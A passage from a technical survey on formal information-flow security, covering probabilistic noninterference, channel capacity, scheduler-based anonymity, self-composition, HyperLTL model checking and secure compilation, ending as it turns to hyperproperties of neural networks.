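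Timing is harder to handle, because every implementation takes time and most specifications omit it. Morgan's triples contain no clock, and the 2025 method for concurrent systems assumes that scheduling does not depend on secrets and leaves timing out of what threads can observe. Adding a visible clock to the specification would bring timing within the theory, but designers would then have to specify how long each operation may take, which is the kind of detail they hope to postpone.

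Baumann, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement*, allow a refinement to introduce new observations, including side channels such as timing, provided these give the observer no knowledge that was not already available in the abstract model. Because of this flexibility, two refinements that are secure separately may not be secure when one program runs after the other, so their approach loses a property that Morgan treats as essential. Baumann and colleagues propose to restore it with extra conditions on the states before and after each part, which developers have to find and prove. Their refinement also doesn't automatically preserve noninterference, because a more detailed system may contain secrets that the abstract model never had.

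## Third view: give every choice a probability

Morgan's shadow records which secrets remain possible but not how likely they are, so it accepts a cipher whose key is almost always 0. Under the third view, the specification gives every choice a probability, and the secret must not affect the probability of anything the low observer might see. Researchers call this requirement probabilistic noninterference.

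Fixing the odds also removes the freedom that causes the refinement paradox. "Recommend A or B" lets a programmer consult the diary before choosing. If the specification is instead "Toss a fair coin, then recommend A for heads and B for tails", the programmer can't do this, because a program that always recommends A to the friend of a healthy owner doesn't give A and B equal odds.

Clarkson and Schneider trace the definition to research around 1990, when Gray and others used information theory to study covert channels, which are unintended ways of passing information.

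### Equal odds for every secret

A probabilistic system moves from one state to the next with a known probability. Clarkson and Schneider write these probabilities into the states, so that a set of traces can still represent the system. Let PR be the set of all systems of this kind, and let Init(T) be the initial states of T. Write Pr(s, t) for the probability that the system, started in state s, produces a finite trace with the same low events as t. Then

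PNI = {T ∈ PR : for all s₁, s₂ ∈ Init(T), if low(s₁) = low(s₂), then Pr(s₁, t) = Pr(s₂, t) for every finite trace t}.

If two initial states differ only in their secrets, every low observation must have the same probability from both. A diary assistant that tosses a coin passes if it uses the same coin whether the owner is well or ill, even if that coin is biased. An assistant fails if it almost always recommends A when the owner is well and B when the owner is ill, even though it satisfies generalized noninterference.

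The definition also separates good ciphers from bad ones. If a fair random key bit encrypts a one-bit message, each ciphertext has probability ½ for both messages. If the key is 0 nine times out of ten, the ciphertext 0 has probability 0.9 for one message and 0.1 for the other. Probabilistic noninterference accepts only the cipher with the fair key, while observational determinism rejects both ciphers and generalized noninterference accepts both.

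Probabilistic noninterference is not hyperliveness, because adding traces cannot always remove a leak. For example, if an assistant recommends A with probability 1 when the owner is well and B with probability 1 when the owner is ill, the recommendation reveals the owner's health, and no additional traces can change that.

According to Clarkson and Schneider, the policy is hypersafety if the state space must be finite, but not if it can be infinite. In any violation, some low observation has different probabilities from two initial states that look alike. If the state space is finite, only finitely many finite traces start in either state and produce this observation, and together they fix both probabilities and prove the violation. If it is infinite, the probabilities may depend on infinitely many traces, and any finite set of them might be compatible with a secure system that behaves differently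 in states outside those traces. Gray required a finite state space, so Gray's version is hypersafety. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, allow infinitely many states, and their version is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness.

Even when the policy is hypersafety, an ordinary tester cannot prove a violation. The traces in the theory include the probability of each step, but someone who runs a real program sees only how often each output occurs. A hundred recommendations of A in a row make it very unlikely that the program is choosing with a fair coin, but do not rule it out.

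### Refining a coin toss

Ordinary refinement deletes traces, which makes little sense for a probabilistic system. If we delete the trace in which a coin lands tails, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1. McIver and Morgan therefore use a model in which a program maps each initial state to a set of probability distributions over final states. The distributions describe the random choices, and the size of the set reflects how much the specification leaves open. One program refines another if, for every initial state, its set is a subset of the other's.

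A fair coin toss gives a set with one member, the distribution (½, ½). The set's only non-empty subset is itself, so only a fair coin toss refines a fair coin toss. "Always 0" is not a refinement, because its distribution, (1, 0), is not in the set.

The open choice "0 or 1" gives a much larger set, which contains (p, 1 − p) for every p from 0 to 1. A programmer may keep any of these distributions, and may keep a different one for each initial state. If the initial state includes a secret bit, the programmer can keep (1, 0) when the bit is 0 and (0, 1) when it is 1, so the program outputs the secret.

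Fixing the probabilities protects a specification against every refinement because the derivation of determinism in the first view still works if we replace each output with a distribution over outputs. Every implementation is secure exactly when, for each public input, the specification allows only one distribution, the same for every secret. Roscoe's determinism is the special case in which this distribution gives one output probability 1.

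Giving every choice a probability also takes harmless freedom away from the implementer. If a specification requires a fair coin, a programmer may not simply recommend A every time, even though that would be simpler and reveal nothing. McIver and Morgan would prefer to write "choose 0 or 1 without looking at h", which would permit any coin and any constant but forbid copying the secret. They found this surprisingly difficult. If such a choice obeys the ordinary laws of programming, a few apparently innocent steps turn it into "set l to h". The argument is close to the one that later led Morgan to assume an observer with perfect recall.

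To block the argument, McIver and Morgan proposed what they called a quantum model. It keeps a separate distribution for the hidden variable h, describing what the observer still does not know, instead of one distribution over all the variables. Copying h into a visible variable collapses this separate distribution, and overwriting the visible variable afterwards does not restore it. In this model, a program that copies the secret no longer refines the open choice. McIver and Morgan considered the details complex and left open whether the model could be made practical.

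### Measuring a leak

Probabilities also make it possible to say how much a program leaks. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a secret h takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(h) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit, a secret with eight equally likely values has 3 bits, and a value the observer already knows has none. Write H(h | l) for the average entropy of h that remains once the observer has seen the public variable l. McIver and Morgan define the information that escapes in one execution as

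H(h | l) before the program runs − H(h | l) after it has run.

The channel capacity of a program is the largest value this difference can take, over all initial distributions and all ways of settling the open choices. A program is secure if its capacity is zero. The table gives their results. Its last column is for the case where h and l each have eight possible values.

| Program | Capacity in bits | Eight values each |
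|---|---|---|
| Set l to h | log₂ of the number of secrets | 3 |
| Set h to l | log₂ of the number of secrets | 3 |
| Shuffle h by adding 1 and wrapping around | 0 | 0 |
| Set l to the parity of h | 1 | 1 |
| Choose l freely | log₂ of the number of secrets or of public values, whichever is smaller | 3 |

The second program counts as a leak because the observer knows the new secret. The last program counts as a leak because an implementer could settle the choice by copying h into l. If that program instead draws l at random with fixed probabilities, its capacity falls to zero because l is then independent of h.

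Capacity is usually very hard to calculate, so McIver and Morgan look for simpler ways to show that it is zero. For programs without random choices, they prove that it is enough to consider a secret whose values are all equally likely at the start. If the values are still equally likely at the end, whatever the observer sees in l, the program is secure. A program passes this test only if it does nothing to the secret except shuffle its values.

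They apply their theory to a shared file system in which no two files may have the same name. Suppose a low user tries to create a file called "merger". If the system refuses and the low user has no file with that name, a high user must have one. The leak comes from an ordinary error message, and one attempt can reveal a full bit, because the response shows whether the secret file exists.

Gray's notion of capacity instead measures the rate at which a system can keep leaking information. Clarkson and Schneider classify "the channel capacity is k bits" as hyperliveness, because later behaviour can always raise or lower the rate. A system that reveals one secret at the start and nothing afterwards has a long-run rate of zero but violates probabilistic noninterference.

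### A system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret

Clarkson and Schneider's example of the refinement paradox is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit h. Suppose it does these three things with probabilities a, b and c, which add up to 1. An observer sees the output 1 in two cases: when the system picks the constant 1, and when it picks h and h is 1. Therefore

Pr(output 1 | h = 1) = b + c

Pr(output 1 | h = 0) = b.

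These are equal only if c = 0, so the system satisfies probabilistic noninterference only if it never outputs the secret.

Now let all three probabilities be ⅓ and let h be a fair bit. The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The output equals h two times out of three, so the uncertainty that remains is

⅓ log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.918 bits,

and the leak is about 0.082 bits. The possibilistic definition accepts this system, although it already leaks before anyone refines it.

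| a | b | c | Chance of output 1 if h = 0 | Chance of output 1 if h = 1 | Leak in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.082 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.919 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third row corresponds to a program by O'Neill and colleagues. The program reads a secret number and publishes its parity with probability 0.99 and the opposite parity with probability 0.01. It also passes a possibilistic test, although it reveals nearly the whole bit.

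A small leak also grows with repetition. If the system with equal thirds runs 11 times with the same secret and makes fresh choices each time, an observer who guesses the more frequent output is right about 88% of the time.

The obvious repair is to remove the option of outputting h. This doesn't help in the possibilistic theory, but it works when every choice has a probability. The program "output 0 or 1, each with probability ½" leaks nothing, and neither does any refinement of it.

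### Schedulers that can see the secret

Specification writers can rarely assign a probability to every choice. A system may make some choices at random with known probabilities but leave open the order in which its components run. To analyse such a system, theorists introduce a scheduler, a rule that selects the next step based on everything that has happened so far. Once the scheduler is fixed, only the random choices remain, and every observation has a definite probability. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, treats implementing a specification as choosing a scheduler for it.

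But "everything that has happened so far" includes the secret. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (Andrés, 2011) illustrates this with Chaum's dining cryptographers. Three cryptographers have finished dinner. Either one of them or an outside party will pay, and each cryptographer learns privately whether he is to pay. They want to find out whether one of them is paying without revealing which one.

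1. Each cryptographer tosses a coin that only he and one neighbour can see, so everyone sees two coins.
2. Each announces whether his two coins agree or disagree. If he is paying, he announces the opposite.
3. If the number of "disagree" announcements is odd, one of the cryptographers is paying.

With fair coins, the announcements reveal nothing about which cryptographer paid. But the protocol doesn't fix the order of the announcements. A scheduler with access to the secret can put the payer last, and then anyone can identify the payer from the order.

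An earlier definition of anonymity required equal probabilities under every possible scheduler. Andrés considers this too strong, because for most protocols some scheduler leaks the secret, whereas real schedulers usually can't look inside the components they run. He therefore allows only "admissible" schedulers. In his model, the scheduler sees a screen with one button for each component that is ready to act. It can use earlier screens, the buttons it pressed and the public outputs to choose a button, but it never sees a secret choice. If two histories have looked the same on the screen, it must press the same button. A system is strongly anonymous if, under every admissible scheduler, each observation is equally probable for every secret. The dining cryptographers protocol meets this definition.

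The result also depends on what the observer can see. Suppose one secret wakes component Q and another wakes component T, and both then produce the same output. An observer who sees only the output learns nothing about the secret, but one who also sees which component is running learns it. Andrés proves that if a system is strongly anonymous to an observer who sees which components run, it is also strongly anonymous to one who conspires with the scheduler and so also sees which components are waiting.

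Andrés proves that the dining cryptographers are anonymous by showing that one can swap the behaviour of any two suspects without changing what the scheduler sees. Such a symmetry guarantees anonymity, but some anonymous systems lack one. There may be no general algorithm for deciding anonymity. Other researchers have proved that related problems with restricted schedulers are undecidable, and Andrés suspects that this one is too.

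Hiding the secret from the scheduler doesn't always prevent a leak. Suppose Q and T behave identically, each performing two public actions, a and b, in either order. The scheduler can still see which component has woken up. If it lets Q do a first and T do b first, the order reveals which one woke up, and therefore the secret. Andrés excludes this case by requiring components to have no parallel activity of their own, so that the scheduler decides only which of them acts next. In systems with other kinds of open choice, different secrets may leave the scheduler with different options, and he finds it unclear how much of that difference a realistic scheduler could detect.

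Alvim points out the opposite error of assuming that the scheduler helps protect the secret. In one of his examples, a component sends a secret, either a or b, to one of three others. The first always prints a, the second always prints b, and the third prints the secret. This is the earlier system that outputs 0, 1 or h, split into components. Standard tests check whether the system's behaviour with each secret can be matched with the other, and this system passes. But when the third component prints a for the secret a, the system with the secret b can match it only by using the first component instead. To protect the secret this way, the scheduler would need access to it and would have to choose the component accordingly.

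Alvim removes this assumption by splitting the scheduler in two. A global scheduler decides which component acts. The attacker may control it, so it cannot see secrets and must make the same decisions for both secrets. Local schedulers make the choices inside each component and may help hide the secret, but each sees only its own component's history. The example now fails, as it should, because a global scheduler can always pick the component that prints the secret.

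### Users who react and choices fixed in advance

A program's users can also base their choices on what they see, like the insider in Lowe's example who sends messages by reacting to a random bit. O'Neill and colleagues therefore protect the high user's strategy, the rule that determines each input from what this user has seen and done so far. The idea goes back to Wittbold and Johnson. In the probabilistic version, the probability of each sequence of low events must not depend on the high user's strategy.

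Suppose a program tosses a fair coin x, shows it to the high user, reads a bit y from the high user and sends x ⊕ y to the low user. This program fails because the insider's trick works on it. If the program does not show x to the high user, it passes, because x ⊕ y is then a fair bit under every strategy.

Some choices still have no known probability, and O'Neill and colleagues worry about "refinement attacks", in which someone settles such a choice in a way that leaks secrets. They model an implementation as lists of bits fixed before the program starts. Whenever the program reaches an open choice, it takes the next bit from a list. The program must be secure whatever bits the lists contain, even if the low user knows them.

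One list is not enough, because the output can still depend on the secret. Suppose a program reads a secret bit and, if the bit is 0, chooses between two ways of doing nothing. Whatever the bit, it then chooses whether to output 0 or 1. If the list begins 1, 0 and the secret is 0, the first choice uses up the 1, so the program outputs 0. If the secret is 1, it outputs 1. Keeping separate lists for high and low choices solves this problem. O'Neill and colleagues note that a programmer who uses pseudorandom numbers should likewise draw them from separate streams.

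This definition allows choices that the low user can see. A program that reads a secret and then outputs 0 or 1 from the low list is secure, because the list was complete before the secret arrived. But as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, the lists cannot represent a choice that depends on the values of variables. A programmer who replaces the open choice with "output the secret" is making such a choice. The definition therefore protects an implementation only if its choices are independent of the secret, which someone has to check separately.

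No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it meets the definitions, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. O'Neill and colleagues instead adapt a simple set of typing rules that stop high information from reaching low outputs. They prove that every program that obeys the rules satisfies their definitions, including the probabilistic one, even though the rules don't involve probabilities. However, the rules reject the secure version of the program with x ⊕ y because its output is calculated from a high input, so they forbid encryption that the definition would allow.

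### Refinement when the observer's view changes

Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann, in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional — Sometimes*, build probability into refinement. Each system has a "window" through which an adversary watches. A specification's window shows what the adversary is allowed to see, and an implementation's window shows what the designer cannot hide. The two may be quite different. For example, a specification might let the adversary see only a message's length, while the implementation sends a ciphertext over a public network.

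An implementation is a confidentiality-preserving refinement if it meets two conditions:

- Apart from the window, it behaves as the specification allows.
- If two traces of the specification look the same through the specification's window, then every observation through the implementation's window is equally probable for both.

Nobody knows how an implementer will settle the open choices, so the second condition must hold for every assignment of probabilities to them. A single trace always looks the same as itself, so an observation must have the same probability however the open choices are settled. These choices therefore cannot affect what an observer sees, as in the first view, but random choices with known odds can.

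Santen and colleagues prove that the relation is transitive, so developers can refine a system in stages. However, refining one component securely does not always give a secure refinement of the whole system. In their counterexample, a component passes messages to a neighbour, and the specification lets the adversary see only the length of each message. The specified component also sends the constant 0 on a second channel, and the neighbour shows the adversary whatever arrives there. The implementation encrypts each message, shows the adversary the ciphertext and sends the key on the second channel. On its own, the implemented component reveals only the length of each message, but in the complete system the neighbour also reveals the key, so the adversary can decrypt the messages.

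The refinement was unsafe because the specification of the second channel did not show that the channel would later carry a secret. Santen and colleagues state a condition, called non-disclosure, that holds exactly when refining a component preserves confidentiality in the larger system. Designers can reuse their analysis of the component when they check this condition, but they must still examine the rest of the system. Morgan's refinement avoids this extra check but ignores probabilities.

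### Unknown odds and known seeds

One objection to the third view is that people seldom know the exact probabilities. This matters less for the secret than for the system, because probabilistic noninterference compares one fixed secret with another, so nobody needs to know how likely each secret is. Andrés proves the corresponding result for strong anonymity, showing that changing the probabilities of the secrets never changes whether a system satisfies it.

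The odds of the system's own choices matter, and under an exact definition even a small bias is a violation. If an encryption key bit is 0 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, the cipher violates probabilistic noninterference, although it leaks only about 0.0003 bits per message bit. Channel capacity is more informative here because it distinguishes a slight bias from a disastrous one. Differential privacy instead allows the probabilities to differ by a limited factor. When nothing is known about the odds, as with many schedulers, a specification that states them is a guess.

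Another objection is that ordinary programs use a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a long sequence of bits from a short seed, instead of truly random bits. Suppose a program expands a 128-bit seed into a key of a million bits and uses it to encrypt a message of the same length. There are at most 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so a given ciphertext is compatible with at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. The ciphertext has probability zero for every other message, so the program violates probabilistic noninterference. Finding the compatible messages would take an impossible amount of computing, so cryptographers use a weaker requirement, that no feasible computation can tell the ciphertexts of two messages apart. Clarkson and Schneider note that such requirements are hyperproperties too.

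If random choices are what hide the secret, the protection fails completely against an observer who knows the seed. Anyone with the seed can recalculate the key and read the message. In the system that outputs 0, 1 or h with equal probability, an observer who knows the seed can tell which outputs are copies of h. One run in three reveals the whole bit, so the average leak rises from 0.082 bits to a third of a bit. But an assistant that tosses a coin without reading the diary stays secure, because the friend can predict the recommendation from the seed and still learn nothing about the owner's health.

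We can test for this dependence by treating the seed as a low input. Once the seed is fixed, nothing in such a program is random, so every observation has probability 0 or 1. Probabilistic noninterference then requires the same output for every secret, which is the determinism condition from the first view.

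## Fourth view: check the finished system by comparing its executions

The first three views restrict specifications or refinements so that the finished program inherits its security. Under the fourth view, developers refine in the ordinary way, settling the open choices however they like, and then prove that the finished program does not leak secrets.

A finished program usually has few nondeterministic choices left, and without them the competing definitions agree. For example, a deterministic program that accepts every combination of a secret h and a public input l satisfies generalized noninterference exactly when it satisfies observational determinism. For a first run on h₁ and l and a second run on h₂ and l, generalized noninterference requires a run that combines the secret h₁ with the low events of the second run. The program has only one run on h₁ and l, so that run must give the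 same output as the second. This is observational determinism, and the converse is just as easy to prove.

A direct proof also lets people write specifications with harmless visible choices and use standard refinement. It can cover details missing from the specification, such as the speed display on the aircraft website, as long as the model of the program includes them.

The drawback is that the proof has to deal with all the detail of real code, which is why the seL4 team worked from a proof about the specification instead. A leak found at the end may also take a lot of work to remove, as Mantel warned.

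### Running a program beside its copy

Noninterference is defined over pairs of runs, but most verification tools analyze one run at a time. In *Secure information flow by self-composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011) address this by turning two runs of a program into one run of a longer program. The longer program is the original program P followed by a copy P′ in which every variable is renamed, so that x becomes x′. Because the two halves share no variables, neither can affect the other.

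According to Clarkson and Schneider, P is secure if, whenever every low variable l in the combined program equals its copy l′ at the start, every low variable also equals its copy when the program ends, whatever the high variables contained.

For example, suppose l is low, h is high, and x and y are working variables that the observer cannot see:

1. Set x to l + h.
2. Set y to x − h.
3. Set l to 2y.

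Let both halves start with the public value a, and let the secrets be b and c.

| After | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | l = a, h = b | l′ = a, h′ = c |
| Line 1 | x = a + b | x′ = a + c |
| Line 2 | y = a | y′ = a |
| Line 3 | l = 2a | l′ = 2a |

The final values of l and l′ agree for all a, b and c, so the program is secure. Simple typing rules, like those of O'Neill and colleagues, would reject it, but self-composition accepts it because the proof can use the fact that h cancels out.

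Now suppose a programmer changes line 2 to "set y to x". The final values become 2(a + b) and 2(a + c), which differ whenever b and c do. A failed proof can give the programmer two concrete runs that reveal this leak. For example, with a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the outputs are 0 and 2.

The property only covers runs in which the combined program ends. An assistant that never answers if its owner is ill would pass, because a combined run with one ill owner and one healthy owner never ends. The property also ignores running time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, give the example of a loop that subtracts 1 from a secret number until it reaches 0. The loop satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who times it can estimate the secret. Adding a step counter to the low variables would expose this leak.

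### From two copies to k copies

Terauchi and Aiken extended self-composition from noninterference to other properties that two finite traces can refute. They considered only deterministic programs and ignored runs that never end. Clarkson and Schneider removed these limits and generalized the result to k-safety hyperproperties, whose violations can always be demonstrated with at most k runs.

Let Sᵏ be the system that runs k copies of S side by side. Each of its states is a tuple of k states of S, and each of its traces is a tuple of k traces of S. The theorem is that

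for every system S and every k-safety hyperproperty K, there is a safety property P such that S satisfies K if and only if Sᵏ satisfies P.

To construct P, start with all tuples of k traces and remove each one that has a moment at which its k unfinished runs already prove a violation of K. P is a safety property because every tuple outside it fails at a definite moment. The two directions of the theorem are then short:

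- If S violates K, at most k unfinished runs of S prove it. Put these runs side by side, repeating one if there are fewer than k, and let them continue. The result is a trace of Sᵏ outside P.
- If Sᵏ has a trace outside P, its components are runs of S, and their beginnings prove that S violates K.

A developer can therefore prove a k-safety requirement with an invariant, as for any safety property. In the three-line program, the useful invariant is that y = y′ after line 2. The number of state combinations grows quickly with k, since a system with a million states can have 10¹² pairs of states and 10¹⁸ triples. The theorem does not cover hypersafety requirements with no fixed k, such as the rule that a system must never output all the shares of a secret, however many there are.

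No trace property of Sᵏ is equivalent to generalized noninterference of S, for any number of copies k. If one were, then whenever S satisfied generalized noninterference, every refinement S′ of S would too, because every tuple of traces of S′ is also a tuple of traces of S. But refinement can break generalized noninterference.

If two copies of the diary assistant produce (0, A) and (1, B), a third copy might produce (1, A) instead of the required (0, B). That doesn't show whether the assistant can produce (0, B). Self-composition checks that every combination of runs is acceptable, but this policy only requires that one suitable third run exist.

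### A logic that quantifies over runs

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced HyperLTL to express both kinds of requirement in one language. It extends linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard logic for single traces. In LTL, G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". HyperLTL adds ∀, which means "for all traces", and ∃, which means "there is a trace". Each variable is marked with the trace it belongs to.

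Let l, h and o be a low input, a high input and a low output, each a single bit, and write l(π) for the value of l on the trace π. Finkbeiner gives this formula for observational determinism:

∀π₁ ∀π₂. (l(π₁) ↔ l(π₂)) → G (o(π₁) ↔ o(π₂)).

The formula compares low inputs only at the start, so it suits programs that read their public input once. For generalized noninterference, the formula is

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₃. G ((h(π₁) ↔ h(π₃)) ∧ (l(π₂) ↔ l(π₃)) ∧ (o(π₂) ↔ o(π₃))).

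Here π₃ is the run that combines the other two.

Users of the logic can also adjust a policy to allow deliberate leaks. A login program has to reveal whether a password is correct, so it cannot satisfy noninterference. Clarkson and colleagues add a condition to observational determinism so that it compares two runs only if the entered password is correct in both or wrong in both. The program may then reveal whether the password is correct, but nothing else.

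HyperLTL cannot express some requirements, such as that all runs meet a common deadline when the formula doesn't fix that deadline in advance. Stronger logics can express this one, and Finkbeiner reports that checking remains decidable for many of these logics.

### Why "there is a trace" is expensive

A model checker decides whether a formula holds for a finite model of a system. The basic algorithm for HyperLTL looks for a violation. A violation of observational determinism consists of two runs, so the algorithm can search the pairs of states that two copies of the model reach together. To prove a violation of generalized noninterference, it must find two runs and show that no suitable third run exists.

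The algorithm represents sets of runs by automata, machines that read traces and accept some of them. For generalized noninterference, it works from the inside out:

1. It builds an automaton that accepts three traces if the third correctly combines the first two.
2. It combines this automaton with the system, so that the third trace must be a real run, and then erases the third trace. The new automaton accepts two traces if some suitable third run exists.
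3. It builds the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the pairs for which no suitable third run exists.
4. It checks whether any two runs of the system form such a pair.

Step 3 takes the most computation. After step 2, the automaton may have many possible computations on the same pair, because different choices of the erased trace can lead to different computations. The complement accepts a pair only if all of these computations fail, so it has to track them together. An automaton with 30 states has 2³⁰, or about a billion, sets of states, and infinite traces require further bookkeeping. Every switch between "for all" and "there is" requires another complement.

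Finkbeiner gives the resulting complexity for finite-state systems. The table shows how much memory the check needs in the worst case as the system grows and the formula stays the same.

| Switches between ∀ and ∃ | Example | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | Observational determinism | Logarithmic, for a machine that may guess |
| One | Generalized noninterference | Polynomial |
| Two | | Exponential |
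| Each further switch | | One more exponential |

Logarithmic memory is enough to store the positions of a few copies in the system, and problems that can be solved with that much memory take only polynomial time. For problems that need polynomial memory, the known algorithms can take exponential time. Systems without loops are easier to check, and if the states form a tree, logarithmic memory is enough for any number of switches.

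Recursive programs are harder to check because their chains of unfinished calls can grow without limit. Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann (2026) recall in *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* that checking such programs is decidable for LTL but undecidable for HyperLTL, even for formulas that only require two suitable runs to exist. A formula describing a violation of observational determinism has this form. Checking is undecidable because comparing two runs requires two separate call stacks, and a machine with two stacks can simulate any computer. It becomes decidable again if the formula may compare only runs that make calls and return from them in step.

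The logic can also help find a secure refinement. In controller synthesis, a tool receives a model in which some transitions are under the designer's control, and removes some of those until the formula holds. Finkbeiner reports that this problem is decidable for HyperLTL. Designers can first compute the most permissive system with the required behaviour, then remove the transitions that cause leaks. Finding a program from the formula alone is undecidable, even for some formulas that use only "for all".

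### Model checkers and their limits

The first HyperLTL model checker, a 2014 prototype, handled formulas with at most one switch. Clarkson and colleagues considered it impractical for real programs. Later tools handle formulas without a switch by self-composition, which lets them use ordinary hardware model checkers. For formulas with a switch, researchers have tried several ways to reduce the computation required.

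One method treats the formula as a game. An opponent builds the "for all" runs step by step, and a player builds the "there is" run alongside them. If the player has a winning strategy, the formula holds. The method can fail to verify a secure system because the player doesn't know the opponent's future moves. Suppose the diary assistant chooses the restaurant at the start if its owner is well, but at the last moment if its owner is ill. Both recommendations are possible either way, so the assistant satisfies generalized noninterference. But a player who must match an ill owner's run with a healthy owner's run has to choose the restaurant before the opponent does. Researchers fix this by giving the player "prophecy variables", which carry information about the opponent's future moves.

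Bounded model checking explores runs only up to a fixed length. It finds short counterexamples quickly but usually cannot rule out longer ones.

*OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, November 2026) presents a tool that keeps the basic algorithm but makes the automata smaller. For example, it doesn't create a separate state for each value of a variable that never changes. It also splits formulas into parts and explores the final complement only as far as necessary.

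One of Pacheco's examples is a program with three threads that compares a secret three-bit PIN with a number called the mask. The mask decreases as the program runs, and the outcome of the comparison can affect a public result. The policy requires that for every run in which each thread keeps getting turns, some run with a different PIN ends with the same result. When the mask could start at any value, OmegaHyper took 0.7 seconds to find a leak, a run with PIN 001 that ends with the result 010, which no other PIN can produce. Neither of its two predecessors could solve this case. When the mask had to start below the PIN, the two were never equal, and OmegaHyper proved that the policy holds.

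Pacheco tested OmegaHyper and five other tools or tool versions on 120 published benchmarks, using a laptop and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. OmegaHyper solved 113, including 22 that neither predecessor solved and 37 that no bounded tool solved. Most of those 37 required proving that no run of a certain kind exists, the task at which bounded tools are weakest. Bounded tools solved four of the seven benchmarks that OmegaHyper failed to solve, all with short counterexamples in very large models. No tool solved the other three.

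These results are weak evidence about formulas with several switches, since only two of the benchmarks have more than one. The models are also small compared with most software. The largest that OmegaHyper solved has about 10¹⁵ states counting all the copies together, but three copies of a system with only 100,000 states would have that many.

### Proofs about programs with unbounded memory

Model checkers of this kind need a finite model, but many programs allocate memory as they run. For these programs, people can write proofs in a program logic, a set of rules for deriving what holds after each command. *Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) presents the first such logic for these programs that allows any combination of "for all" and "there is". Its assertions describe the whole set of states a program might be in.

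Their main example proves generalized noninterference for a program with three steps:

1. A function splits the public data into two values, x and y. It is deterministic.
2. Another function calculates o from x and the secret h. It may make open choices, but it satisfies generalized noninterference.
3. The program outputs o + y.

Step 1 gives the same x and y to any two runs with the same public data. Because step 2 satisfies generalized noninterference, there is a third run with the first run's secret and the second run's o. This third run also has the same y, so its output equals the second run's output.

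The logic lets people prove each step using only the memory the step touches, then carry over facts about the rest of memory. But they can't carry over a claim that some run exists, because the next step might never finish. Gospodinov and colleagues checked that their rules are sound with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

*Formalization of security*, a survey published in July 2026, describes three other general frameworks with machine-checked proofs. Proofs of noninterference for particular systems are much more common, and the survey lists some for kernels, software for running virtual machines, a web browser and a conference management system.

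### Compilation after the proof

The main objection to the fourth view is that the proof seldom covers the program that actually runs, because compilation refines the program again after the proof. Developers who doubt that security carries over from the specification to the source code have no obvious reason to assume that it carries over from the source code to the compiled program.

Compilers do introduce leaks. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) discusses a program that overwrites a secret key with 0 after using it. If the program never reads the key's variable again, an optimizing compiler may remove the overwrite as unnecessary. The program still produces the same outputs from the same inputs, but the key stays in memory, where an attacker may find it.

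Compilers can also undo protection against timing attacks. Cryptographers write "constant-time" code, in which secrets affect neither the branches the program takes nor the memory addresses it uses. According to *Formalization of security*, mainstream compilers often break this protection by adding branches.

One reply is to prove that the compiler preserves the property. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs that the Jasmin compiler and a slightly modified version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, keep constant-time code constant-time. Namjoshi and Tabajara consider such proofs infeasible for GCC and LLVM, which have millions of lines of code.

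One proposal is to check each compilation separately. The compiler outputs a "witness", a relation between the states of the compiled program and those of the source, and an independent checker tests it. A bug in the compiler or witness generator may make the check fail, but it cannot make an invalid witness pass, so nobody has to verify the compiler itself.

For policies such as observational determinism, the method again uses copies. An automaton watches k copies of the compiled program for violations, and the same automaton watches k copies of the source. The witness must match every step on the compiled side with a step on the source side, so that every violation in the compiled program has a counterpart in the source. An example is a source program that ends with these steps:

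1. Read a secret into x.
2. Set y to 42.
3. Set z to y − 41.
4. Set x to x × (z − 1).

The final memory is always x = 0, y = 42 and z = 1, so it reveals nothing about the secret. A compiler can work out the constants in advance and replace the last two lines with "set z to 1" and "set x to 0". The witness relates states at the same line with the same values, and records which variables have known constant values at that line. An automatic solver can check the witness one step at a time.

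Policies that require another run to exist need a second relation, which shows that the source and compiled programs can match each other's steps on the same inputs. Without it, the compiler could remove the run that made the source secure.

Namjoshi and Tabajara also explain why it isn't enough to require that secure source code compile to secure machine code. If the source already reveals whether a key is valid, it is insecure, so this requirement would allow the compiler to reveal the whole key. They instead require every violation in the compiled program to match one in the source with the same inputs and the same cause. This resembles Morgan's test, which checks whether a program is at least as secure as its specification.

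The other reply is to check the machine code directly, as Murray and Sewell did when they extended the seL4 theorems to the kernel's binary. The model must still include whatever the attacker can see, such as a key left in memory. To protect against attackers who can read a program's working memory after it returns, researchers have extended the Jasmin compiler to overwrite that memory, so the protection no longer depends on an instruction that an optimizer might remove.

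## Differential privacy, individual fairness and robustness as hyperproperties

A neural network rarely has a specification from which it could inherit security. Its developers train it on examples and then have to find out how it behaves, but they may still want guarantees. A bank may need a credit model whose answers do not depend on an applicant's race, and a hospital may want to publish a model without revealing whose records it used for training. Like noninterference, these requirements are defined by comparing runs. Which of the four views can help depends on how many runs are compared and whether the comparison is between outputs or probabilities.

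For a model that makes predictions, a trace can be an input-output pair. A deterministic model f has exactly one trace (x, f(x)) for each input x.

### One run or two

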